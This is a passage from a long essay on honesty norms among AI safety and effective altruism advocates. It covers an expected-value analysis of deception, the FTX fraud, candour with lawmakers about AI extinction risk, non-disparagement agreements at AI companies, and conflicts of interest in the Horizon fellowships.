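| 5% (the truth) | 25 | loss of 15 |

She is wrong by only four percentage points, but that is enough to make a bad bet look good. She is unlikely to learn of her error from experience, because she will probably get away with it the first time whether the true risk is 1% or 5%. She may then mistake her luck for good judgement and try again.

Even unselfish errors can do damage. Imagine a hundred people in her position whose honest estimates vary around 5%. If ten of them guess below 2%, those ten will go ahead, and the chance that at least one gets caught is about 40%. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and all hundred share the damage. Someone with an accurate estimate can also go wrong by counting only her own share of the damage. If 50 of the 500 units would fall on her, her expected loss is 2.5, well below the gain.

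Christiano argues that a low risk of exposure may not help even someone who has estimated it correctly. To deter a wrong they have a 5% chance of detecting, others have to punish it about ten times as severely as one they have a 50% chance of detecting. They also have fewer such cases to learn from, so each one changes their opinion more, and they tend to think that what a person does when she expects to escape notice reveals her real character. For example, if exposure does the wrongdoer 500 units of harm when the risk is 5%, it might do as much as 2,500 when the risk is 1%, and the expected harm would be 25 either way. Christiano does not claim that the adjustment is exact, but to the extent that it holds, hiding a deception better gains nothing on average.

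All of this concerns only the harm of being found out. Deception also wrongs the people deceived, and they may lose something by it, even if they never learn of it.

### The fraud at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, who suggested that he could do much good by earning a lot of money and giving it away. Bankman-Fried became a trader, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and in 2017 founded Alameda Research, a trading firm whose early staff came largely from the movement. He started FTX two years later. Investors at one point valued it at $32 billion, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously* (2026).

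He funded work on the long-term future mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 with AI safety among its priorities and MacAskill among its advisers. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes. FTX and Alameda also invested $500 million in Anthropic. When FTX failed, the fund's team resigned and warned that the fund would be unable to honour many of its committed grants.

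Some of the money Bankman-Fried gave away belonged to FTX's customers. He told customers, investors and regulators that deposits were safe while he secretly moved deposits to Alameda, where they covered losses and paid for property, political donations and investments. FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers asked for their money back and it could not pay them.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy. Three of his four closest deputies, who had pleaded guilty, testified that he had told them to use customers' deposits to cover shortfalls at Alameda, as Protos reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* (2026). The court found that customers had lost more than $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered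 him to forfeit $11 billion. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

He has since petitioned the Supreme Court. His lawyers argue that FTX always had enough assets to repay its customers, who have now received their money with substantial interest, and that the trial judge should have let the jury hear this (The Block, *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction*, 2026). The appeals court had already rejected that defence, because a person can commit fraud without intending any overall loss. The defence amounts to saying that the deception turned out all right, but the customers had not agreed to the risk, and their repayment depended on a bankruptcy process and the later value of FTX's assets.

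### What the movement's leaders said, and what they had heard

The public response was quick and nearly unanimous. On 10 November 2022, before anyone had established the facts, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger posted an essay on the movement's forum titled "We must be very clear: fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable". A day later, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' funds, he had abandoned the movement's principles, and that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose the idea that ends justify means. He cited earlier warnings against this idea, including Karnofsky's essay and a passage in his own *What We Owe the Future*. He also said he would be ashamed if goodwill towards the movement had helped to launder a fraud.

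These statements accurately described what leaders had written, but were less satisfying as an account of what they had done. In March 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in Time that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had begun warning leaders of the movement about him in 2018, after a group of senior staff walked out of Alameda. They told leaders, including MacAskill, that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy and refused to adopt ordinary business controls. Yet in March 2022, when Bankman-Fried was interested in joining Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, MacAskill vouched for him in a message to Musk.

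The warnings did not amount to knowledge of a crime, since FTX did not exist when the staff walked out and Alter found no early employee who claimed to have foreseen fraud on this scale. But people can decline to vouch for a man, or ask who audits his accounts, without proof of theft. Karnofsky, MacAskill and others had endorsed integrity in public, but the norm had not reached the next stage of adoption because no rule made anyone apply it to a large donor. Investigations and reforms came later.

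Some people lower down had doubts too. Abraham Rowe, who runs charities within the movement, recalls in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026) that six months before the collapse he drafted a post criticising the campaign of Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate backed by Bankman-Fried's money. He feared that the movement was one bad news story away from ruin, and he never published the draft. He remembers that getting a grant then "basically required that you had a pulse and sounded like an EA", although he accepted a reader's correction that money stayed scarce in fields such as global poverty.

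Rowe says the prospect of donations from Anthropic's staff now gives him some of the same feelings, though he does not suspect a fraud. In the replies, Ben West said he knew few real examples of people corrupted by AI money, as opposed to people who had always held unusual views. Another reader answered that intelligent people who had been corrupted would look much the same, because they would have thoughtful reasons that are hard to dismiss. If that is right, Yudkowsky's advice is hard to follow just when people need it, because neither the person nor her friends can tell the bias from an argument.

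### Whether the philosophy contributed

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, gave the most direct evidence that it did. She testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought utilitarian justifications of rules against lying and stealing did not work. She said the only rule he accepted was to do whatever would create the most utility, and that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal. She was a cooperating witness who hoped for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to spread the blame. But he had said similar things in public. In a March 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he was willing to keep accepting a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it.

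If her account is accurate, he had come across the argument that a utilitarian should keep ordinary rules and thought it was mistaken, which weakens the defence that he simply failed to listen. Yudkowsky and Christiano offer reasons for restraint, but these only work on people who find them convincing.

Some evidence also suggests that philosophy had little to do with the fraud. In messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried seemed to agree that his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, although he later said he had meant something narrower. Fraudsters commonly buy property and political influence, and people with no interest in moral theory also steal from their customers. In April 2024, MacAskill wrote that he doubted the fraud resulted from careful calculation. He had been reading about white-collar crime, including Eugene Soltes's *Why They Do It*,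 which describes executives who broke the law with surprisingly little thought about costs and benefits.

Judge Kaplan saw more calculation in it, saying at sentencing that Bankman-Fried knew he was doing wrong and had made a bad bet on his chances of getting caught. That is very close to the error in the worked example. But people without any philosophy make the same bet, so the judge's finding does not show where Bankman-Fried's confidence came from.

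Part of the disagreement comes from confusing what utilitarianism justifies with the effects it has. Chappell, who posted his essay on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, argued that utilitarianism does not justify acts like these. A critic quoted by one of his readers was talking about its effects. The critic said that utilitarians never conduct a proper post-mortem when their tool is involved in a moral disaster, and that MacAskill would learn nothing if he treated the problem as one man's lack of integrity. Chappell replied that he and the critic might not disagree. Both claims can be true, because a theory can forbid fraud when people apply it correctly and still attract or encourage some who apply it badly. Karnofsky had made the same observation in an appendix to his essay, writing that spreading a goal can be bad for the goal.

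One case cannot show whether utilitarians commit more fraud than other financiers. Ellison's testimony makes it likely that utilitarianism weakened at least one person's resistance to fraud, and perhaps gave Bankman-Fried a way to describe recklessness as courage. It seems much less likely that the philosophy caused the fraud by itself, since many people have read the same books without stealing. But even if it only failed to prevent the fraud, that is a weak defence for a movement that had presented Bankman-Fried as a model donor, and the Khaleej Times still describes him as "once the face of EA".

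### When the stakes are said to be extinction

A reader of Chappell's essay accepted his distinction between naive and prudent utilitarians but thought it failed for AI. He wrote that if preventing extinction has nearly infinite value, many prudent utilitarians would still endorse stealing money to fund AI safety research, especially as very powerful AI gets closer.

The worked example supports him if the gain rises from 10 units to 1,000 while the harm from exposure stays at 500, since the deception would then do more good than harm even if exposure were certain. But the harm would grow too, because a scandal would also damage the work of preventing extinction by driving away donors, officials and recruits. Suppose that the stolen money lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and that exposure would raise it by 5 points. If V is the value of avoiding extinction, the theft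 gains 0.001V and exposure loses 0.05V, so the theft does more good than harm in expectation only when the risk of exposure is below 0.001V ÷ 0.05V. V cancels out, so the break-even risk is still 2%, however high the stakes.

The problem is that the savings of a million customers hardly count next to V, so the calculation rules out the theft only because exposure might embarrass the thieves. That reason holds only if there is a future in which the embarrassment matters. An advocate who expects the decisive moment next month and exposure next year can count the harm from exposure as zero. So the case for honesty that rests on long-term results is weakest for the people who are most frightened, and their estimate of how much time is left can also be wrong in their own favour.

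Chappell sets such cases aside as wild hypotheticals, like the ticking bomb, and points out that moderate believers in moral rules also allow exceptions to avert disaster. This reply works for most people but less well for AI safety advocates, many of whom think an actual catastrophe is fairly likely within their lifetimes.

Another option is to stop defending the rule by its results alone. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) argues that we trust a person who abhors lying more than one who avoids it to protect her reputation, and that people may be suspicious of integrity valued purely for its results. A consequentialist therefore has a reason to become someone who will not lie. Karnofsky comes close to this when he writes that honesty is usually useful but that he also thinks "it's just good". A person who has really changed in this way will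 not reopen the question when the stakes rise. If she does, she was only following a policy, and others were right to discount it.

Anyone who defends a moral rule by its results has to admit that an advocate might occasionally be wrong to refuse to break it. Yudkowsky answers that the rule must hold even when breaking it would help, because the person making the decision can't reliably recognize those cases. Christiano's test adds a reason specific to AI safety advocates. A nurse or an accountant who would lie only to prevent human extinction is in practice completely honest, because the occasion will never arise. But an AI safety advocate believes that her grants, testimony and negotiations all bear on extinction. If she allows herself the same exception and the people she deals with know it, they have no reason to believe anything she tells them at work.

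## Saying in public what one believes about AI risk

Critics complain that AI safety advocates don't tell officials what frightens them most. They rarely accuse advocates of lying. Leila, an invented adviser to a senator, thinks AI has a 30% chance of wiping out humanity within twenty years. She briefs him only on AI-assisted cyberattacks because she expects him to stop listening if she mentions extinction. She does worry about cyberattacks, and everything she tells him is true. She recommends a bill that would require a licence to train the largest AI models.

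### Lying, misleading, emphasis and silence

At the end of the briefing, the senator asks whether cyberattacks are the worst thing AI could do. The briefing and Leila's possible answers show four ways of keeping her fear from him.

| Kind of speech | What it involves | Leila's version |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Asserting what you believe is false so that someone will believe it | She answers "Yes" |
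| Misleading by true statements | Choosing true words so that someone will draw a false conclusion | "That's what most of my team works on" |
| Selective emphasis | Choosing which of your real beliefs to put forward, without aiming at a false one | The briefing, before he asked anything |
| Silence | Giving no view on a subject | "I don't give personal forecasts in this job" |

Leila should not lie, since a senator who catches his adviser in one lie has to doubt everything else she told him. The misleading but literally true answer may feel better to her, but he would still end up with the same false belief because he trusted her. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that deliberately misleading people is generally no better than lying to them, outside special settings such as a courtroom. A private briefing has no opposing lawyer to press her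 when she is evasive.

Listeners may also judge omissions more harshly than speakers do. *Meta-Honesty* (Yudkowsky, 2018) cites seven experiments (3,883 participants in total) on lies meant to help the listener. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell such a lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. The experiments did not involve political advice, but they suggest that Leila's clear conscience is a poor guide to how the senator would feel.

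Selective emphasis is harder to judge because nobody can avoid it, and a ban on false sentences does little to limit it. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019), a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that people always choose their words partly for purposes other than informing, if only by picking truths that make them look good.

If Leila thinks cyberattacks alone would justify the bill, she has given the senator a sufficient reason and he can weigh it. If she doesn't, he is weighing the cost of licences against a benefit that is not the real reason for them. He might decide that fixing vulnerable software would be cheaper, and he would be right given what she told him. Or he might pass the bill and later bargain away the clauses that matter only for preventing extinction, because nobody told him what they were for. Christiano's test also counts against her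 in that case, because a senator who knew that she hid her main reasons would have to wonder about them at every meeting.

An advocate in power can honestly decline to share her forecasts about AI risk if she always declines, even when her forecast would be reassuring. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who never says which submarines carry nuclear weapons. The refusal reveals nothing because it is the same whatever the truth is.

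### The case for full candour

Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, rejected most of these distinctions in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They counted hiding your beliefs as lying if it predictably leads people to believe false things, whatever your intentions. They focused on the belief that a saner world would already have stopped progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, and that carrying on has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. They claimed that many advocates believed this but spoke far more loudly in favour of responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's. When Leahy and Alfour called for a stop, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed.

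Advocates usually defend their reticence by citing the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians treat as respectable. Leahy and Alfour replied that the advocates themselves were the window. If fifty advisers all share Leila's estimate, but each will state it only after ten others have, none of them will speak. A senator who consults all fifty hears only about cyberattacks and reasonably concludes that only cranks worry about extinction, which confirms each adviser's sense that she can't mention it. Together the advisers have misinformed him about what experts think, though none of them has lied.

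Leahy and Alfour wanted funders and senior staff to speak first, since people lower down copy them. They imagined Open Philanthropy announcing its view in a press release, safety staff at AI companies repeating it, and company leaders who agreed then saying so too. They admitted that those who spoke would suffer for it in the short term.

Their post also accused Christiano of the "loudest silence". He replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, and he usually added that this would have significant drawbacks and would need clearer evidence of danger. Another reader doubted that the people accused held the belief attributed to them, because many of them expected policies short of a pause to bring the risk below 10%. Critics who are wrong about what someone privately believes can mistake an honest statement for a lie.

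Readers also found the definition too broad. One said that he takes iron supplements once a week and doesn't mention it, so most people he meets have a false belief about his diet, but nobody would call him a liar. Another gave the example of a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but asks for $15 because it might pass. She is honest as long as she doesn't hide her preference for $20 elsewhere. By that standard, Leila may ask for a modest bill, but she may not let the senator think it would satisfy her.

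A further objection distinguishes stating the danger from endorsing a remedy. One commenter thought scientists had helped by saying publicly that climate change was real, but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm. He wanted advocates to be open about catastrophic risk but saw no duty to call for a pause, which he thought was bad policy. The distinction seems right. Leila owes the senator her estimate of the danger if it bears on his decision, but she need not support any particular response to it.

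In *On Lies and Liars* (2023), Alfour answered some of his critics by explaining that he used "lie" to mean "anti-information", anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This covers accidents and self-deception, such as a colleague who missed five self-imposed deadlines in a row and was sure each time that he would meet the next. Alfour allowed exceptions for murderers at the door and for prying questions about private life. His definition may help you decide whose statements to rely on, but it doesn't help you decide who deserves blame, and most people use the word "liar" to blame someone.

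In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky instead proposed that people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and that, if someone asks them in general terms when they would lie or mislead, they should answer with complete honesty. He doubted that "never say anything false" could be the whole of honesty, since he would lie to Nazis about Jews in his attic, and since the rule favours people who can quickly find a true but harmless reply to "How are you?" He insisted that the proposal was not a licence to lie, because people should be willing to defend every exception in public.

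The senator could ask Leila whether she would ever leave out a serious danger because it sounded strange. If she follows Yudkowsky's code, she has to admit that she would, and he can then ask what she has left out. Yudkowsky worried that the idea was too subtle to spread. It also protects only listeners who think to ask.

### The case for gradual persuasion

A commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating grants, and he described several real people like Leila. They promoted regulation by warning that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. They believed this, but he guessed that most worried more about AI taking over and avoided the subject because others were less likely to take it seriously. He did not consider this lying, since politicians and their advisers normally leave much unsaid. He would have called it lying if they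 had understated their fear when asked directly.

He also explained why experienced people want newcomers to be careful. Some enthusiastic amateurs get a meeting with congressional staff, propose a licensing scheme and show that they don't know how Congress works. The staff are polite but laugh about it afterwards. Six months later an established group proposes nearly the same scheme and finds that the staff already associate it with fools. He thought this effect was real, and admitted that the people he was criticising knew far more about government than he did. One participant in the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* had a similar change of mind. She used to complain about advocates' evasiveness much as Leahy and Alfour did, but grew more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington.

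This is a good argument for learning how Congress works before asking for a meeting, but a weaker one for hiding a belief. The amateurs in the story failed through ignorance, and an expert who mentions extinction might fare better. The commenter had heard secondhand of one person in Washington who lost standing by admitting such fears. He was more troubled that policy staff seemed to press one another to keep quiet. The senator can still hear from others when an adviser chooses her own emphasis, but he can find out less if she discourages her colleagues from speaking.

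Advisers also have good reasons to speak to their audience's concerns. At a US Senate committee hearing in March 2023, the chairman, Gary Peters, asked Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, how worried the committee should be about AI systems finding biological toxins or chemical weapons. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-25*, Matheny answered with a warning about artificially enhanced pathogens. It would be unfair to fault him for not discussing human extinction at that point, since Peters had chosen the subject.

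Peters's last question was about the risk from AGI. According to a commenter's paraphrase, Matheny said that he didn't know, that the question was difficult, and that whatever the risk, the government could usefully require outside tests and track large amounts of computing power. The commenter thought this understated Matheny's real concern and showed that people don't become more candid when asked directly. Another called it a stretch to treat "I don't know" as a lie. Neither gave evidence of what Matheny privately believed, and his answer may have simply described his uncertainty. But a person who is unsure whether the risk is 5% or 50% could give that range, which a senator would want to hear.

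Some advisers speak for an office, which may have no position on extinction or may forbid its staff to discuss confidential findings. They can keep those findings confidential without misleading anyone by saying that there are matters they can't discuss. Another reason for caution is that Leila could be wrong. Her 30% is a contested judgement, and the senator may give it too much weight. But she can tell him who disagrees and why, whereas hiding the number would settle the disagreement for him.

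Alarming the public also carries risks that a private briefing does not. After an attack linked to a man who had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public chat server, Transformer suggested that the violence may have been a foreseeable result of warning the public about extinction before building a broad coalition. PauseAI condemned the attack. A single case like this is a reason to reject violence explicitly and to avoid telling frightened people that nonviolent methods cannot work, but it is hardly a reason to avoid informing legislators.

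### What ControlAI counted

Much of this dispute depends on whether politicians stop listening when someone mentions extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) describes the Direct Institutional Plan, which he devised for the campaign group ControlAI. Its staff brief lawmakers one by one on extinction risk and ask for their public support. He reports that experts had warned him politicians would not listen if he raised superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and had advised him to focus on current issues. In little more than a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign.

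Alfour concludes that lawmakers needed information more than persuasion, since most had never heard of the danger and cared about it once they had. The "spectre" of his title is the AI safety community's tendency to keep finding respectable alternatives to telling people about the risk. Technical people can test models, policy experts can join think tanks that rarely mention extinction, and philanthropists can fund both. He considers each choice defensible by itself but thinks the pattern caused the public to hear about the risk about ten years late. In the comments, he added that people who believe in the risk and work in AI policy are dishonest if they don't make that belief very clear.

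The figures are ControlAI's own counts of meetings and signatures. One critic of *The Spectre* went through the signatories and found 35 members of the House of Commons, about 5% of its 650 seats. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. He searched for recent statements by five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. He also pointed out that 33 MPs signed a motion in February on the dangers of chatbots, which suggests it isn't hard to get that many to support a statement critical of AI.

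Signatories agreed that leading scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. A lawmaker could accept all of that while thinking extinction very unlikely. Signing is also easy for a politician. Another reader contrasted it with passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money, which he thought would require persuading people of a whole view of the world. Alfour answered that he was trying to build a series of public acts, each harder and more important than the last. By his account, the campaign had already led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026.

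ControlAI has since reported larger numbers. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, put the total at 279 lawmakers by March, plus more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. The 279 seems to include the group's newer work in Canada and Germany. ControlAI also says it has briefed the British prime minister's office. But more briefings can't show that candour works better than the alternatives, because nobody briefed similar lawmakers on cyberattacks alone and compared what they did next. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the group's recruitment rate and staffing with those of earlier British campaigns, such as Friends of the Earth's Big Ask on climate change. This comparison can show whether ControlAI recruited quickly for its size, but it can't isolate the effect of mentioning extinction, because the campaigns also differed in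 subject, period and starting advantages.

A proper test would randomly assign the offices that accept a meeting to one briefing or the other, then count the questions, amendments and votes that follow. Until someone runs it, ControlAI's record supports only the conclusion that many politicians will listen to a warning about extinction and some will sign a statement about it. This is enough to refute the advisers who said politicians couldn't hear such a warning at all, and Leila's main excuse, which was much the same. It doesn't support Alfour's further claim that people who chose other work were avoiding the truth. The one superintelligence speech that the critic found relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, a group that tests AI models, and Alfour disparages that kind of work.

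Alfour's own organisation, ControlAI, has faced a similar charge. Before it had the money to focus on extinction, it ran a campaign against deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings of real people). Habryka thought the campaign exaggerated the danger and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. If he guessed correctly, ControlAI was doing what Leila does. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and defended its claims about fraud and sexual abuse.

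### What company staff may say

Contracts, as well as social pressure, may keep employees of AI companies from saying what they believe. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not know that it might explain former employees' silence.

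Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After Piper's report, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take shares back. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise.

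Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed this in June with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. In July Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

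By 2026 staff had somewhat more protection. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January, forbids developers of the most advanced models from stopping or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, if their job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. It does not protect them if they go to a newspaper. An engineer who thinks, as Leila does, that the whole enterprise has a 30% chance of ending in extinction has no specific incident to report. The cultural pressure that Mowshowitz describes also remains, and some of the bluntest warnings still come from people who are leaving, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

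### Where the norm stands on the adoption ladder

The rule against lying to officials has moved furthest up the ladder. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a congressional investigation is a crime in the United States, and courts have convicted people of it, though no AI safety advocate is publicly known to be among them. The wider norm, that advocates with influence should volunteer their real fears, had reached the first stage by 2023. It has since reached the second, because ControlAI and some individual researchers publicly endorse it and practise it themselves. No major funder or policy organisation is known to require it of its staff, and nobody outside those organisations can monitor what an adviser leaves out.

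Company staff's freedom to speak has partly reached the third stage, since OpenAI changed its terms and California passed a law. OpenAI also faced the mild sanction of public embarrassment, but no court or regulator is known to have penalised it over the agreements. People who spoke frankly risked more than those who kept quiet. Kokotajlo was ready to give up most of his family's wealth for the right to criticise his former employer, while advisers who didn't mention extinction risked little more than criticism in a blog post.

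## Disclosing funders, employers and personal ties

Leila could tell the senator everything she fears about AI without telling him who pays her. Suppose her salary comes from a charity whose largest donor owns part of an AI company that would need a licence under her bill. The donor's stake doesn't make her facts about cyberattacks less accurate. But the senator also relies on her judgement, and he would want to know about the donor before deciding how far to trust it.

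### What counts as a conflict of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when she has a duty to use her judgement on other people's behalf and also has an interest that could sway it. The term describes her position, not her conduct, so she may still give excellent advice. Some organisations also want their people to avoid situations that only look like conflicts. The Hastings Center's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* requires every director, officer and employee of the bioethics institute to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict, on the ground that charities have a special duty to keep the public's trust.

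The interest may be financial, such as a salary, a grant or shares, or personal, such as a marriage or a friendship. Critics of AI safety advocates often add ideological ties, meaning membership of a movement or a belief shared with a funder. These are hard to treat as conflicts, because the senator is asking for Leila's beliefs about AI. A doctor who thinks smoking kills has no conflict of interest when she advises on tobacco. But if a funder chose Leila because of what she believes, the senator should know, especially if the same funder chose the advisers in other offices. Otherwise he may give too much weight to the advisers' agreement, not knowing that one funder chose them all for their views.

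Disclosure lets the listener seek a second opinion and lets outsiders check later whether the donor gained. It also discourages arrangements that nobody would want to announce. But it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and listeners may not know how much to allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the volunteers guessed higher. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough, so they did worse than when the conflict stayed secret. A senator can consult other experts, which the volunteers could not, but the result suggests that disclosure alone is not enough to solve the problem.

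### The Horizon fellowships

The best-known dispute about disclosure by AI safety advocates began in October 2023 with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It concerned the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technical experts in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and in 2022 set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, talk to possible hosts until both sides agree on a match, and then stay for a year or two. Most earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000.

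Ten of the first fifteen Horizon fellows went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate, according to a list Open Philanthropy published at the time. A year later, the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed with Josh Hawley that companies should need a licence to work on advanced AI, also had such a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI.

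Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that this was a conflict of interest. He said congressional fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has a specific policy interest, or draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about concealment. He thought that paying the fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the link to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that only seemed independent. Full disclosure would satisfy Skaggs but not Stretton, because the fellows could still work on issues in which their funder has an interest.

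Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not steer them towards particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon could pay them itself. He called it misguided to think that financial gain motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees. That may be true, but Stretton had complained about the fellows' position, not about anyone's motives. Neither Zwetsloot nor Levine would say how much Open Philanthropy was still paying.

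Lazzaro (2023) went further than Politico in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". The word "covertly" is hard to accept because the published list gave each fellow's name and placement. But a page on a foundation's website informs only people who already suspect they should look there. A start-up founder who read Blumenthal's proposal would have had no reason to check whether the senator had a Horizon fellow, and his office would not say whether the fellow had worked on it.

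The recruitment wording is more awkward for Horizon's defenders. An Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. By October 2023 Horizon's fellowship page no longer carried the wording about shared interests, perhaps simply because the new organisation had written its own text. Still, the earlier document weakens the claim that nobody screened for beliefs, because such wording encourages some people to apply and deters others, even if no interviewer asks about it.

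The first class offers some support for Zwetsloot's claim that fellows held varied views. One fellow joined a project on equity in government technology. Another had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, which later helped hold a briefing in Congress on the harms AI already does to civil rights. Politico presented that briefing as part of a counterweight to Open Philanthropy's network. But both fellows went to think tanks, so their views are little evidence of the advice senators received.

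Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Open Philanthropy's network would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones. OpenAI's Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". The network was therefore promoting a policy that one of Anthropic's founders had publicly rejected, which is some evidence that Open Philanthropy's links to the company were not meant to serve it.

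### Where the money came from afterwards

Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon meant to raise money widely and that it refuses donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Tax filings allow a partial check of the first claim. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles them, lists eleven funders that gave Horizon $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. The largest was Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, with $11.8 million, or 39%. Next came the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $14 million between them. Both manage donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose holders recommend grants and need not be named. The filings therefore don't show whether that $14 million came from people at AI companies, from Moskovitz and Tuna again, or from donors with no connection to AI.

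The rule about donors' purposes is difficult to apply and harder to check. Open Philanthropy started the fellowship with catastrophic risks in mind, and Horizon had to decide whether this meant its own largest funder wanted a specific outcome. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, has a written policy that is easier to verify. The centre must disclose every gift above $1,000 and generally refuse donors who will not reveal who they are. An outsider can show a breach by finding an unlisted gift, without having to argue about the donor's purposes.

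Other funders have not pressed Horizon much on conflicts of interest. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, recommends the organisation after interviews with fellows and people in government. It covers Horizon's more than fifty placements, its bipartisan advisory board and the fellows' later careers, but not conflicts of interest.

Horizon has tried to recruit beyond the movement that produced its first funder. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a notice on an effective altruism jobs board, asks for people who are "passionate about making a difference" and welcomes historians, lawyers and doctors. A similar advertisement on a Rutgers University careers page offers $78,000 to more than $190,000 and mentions past placements at the White House and the Department of War. Where an organisation advertises affects who applies, so the Rutgers advertisement is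 better evidence of recruitment outside the movement than any wording in the first notice.

### The law, and other people's fellows

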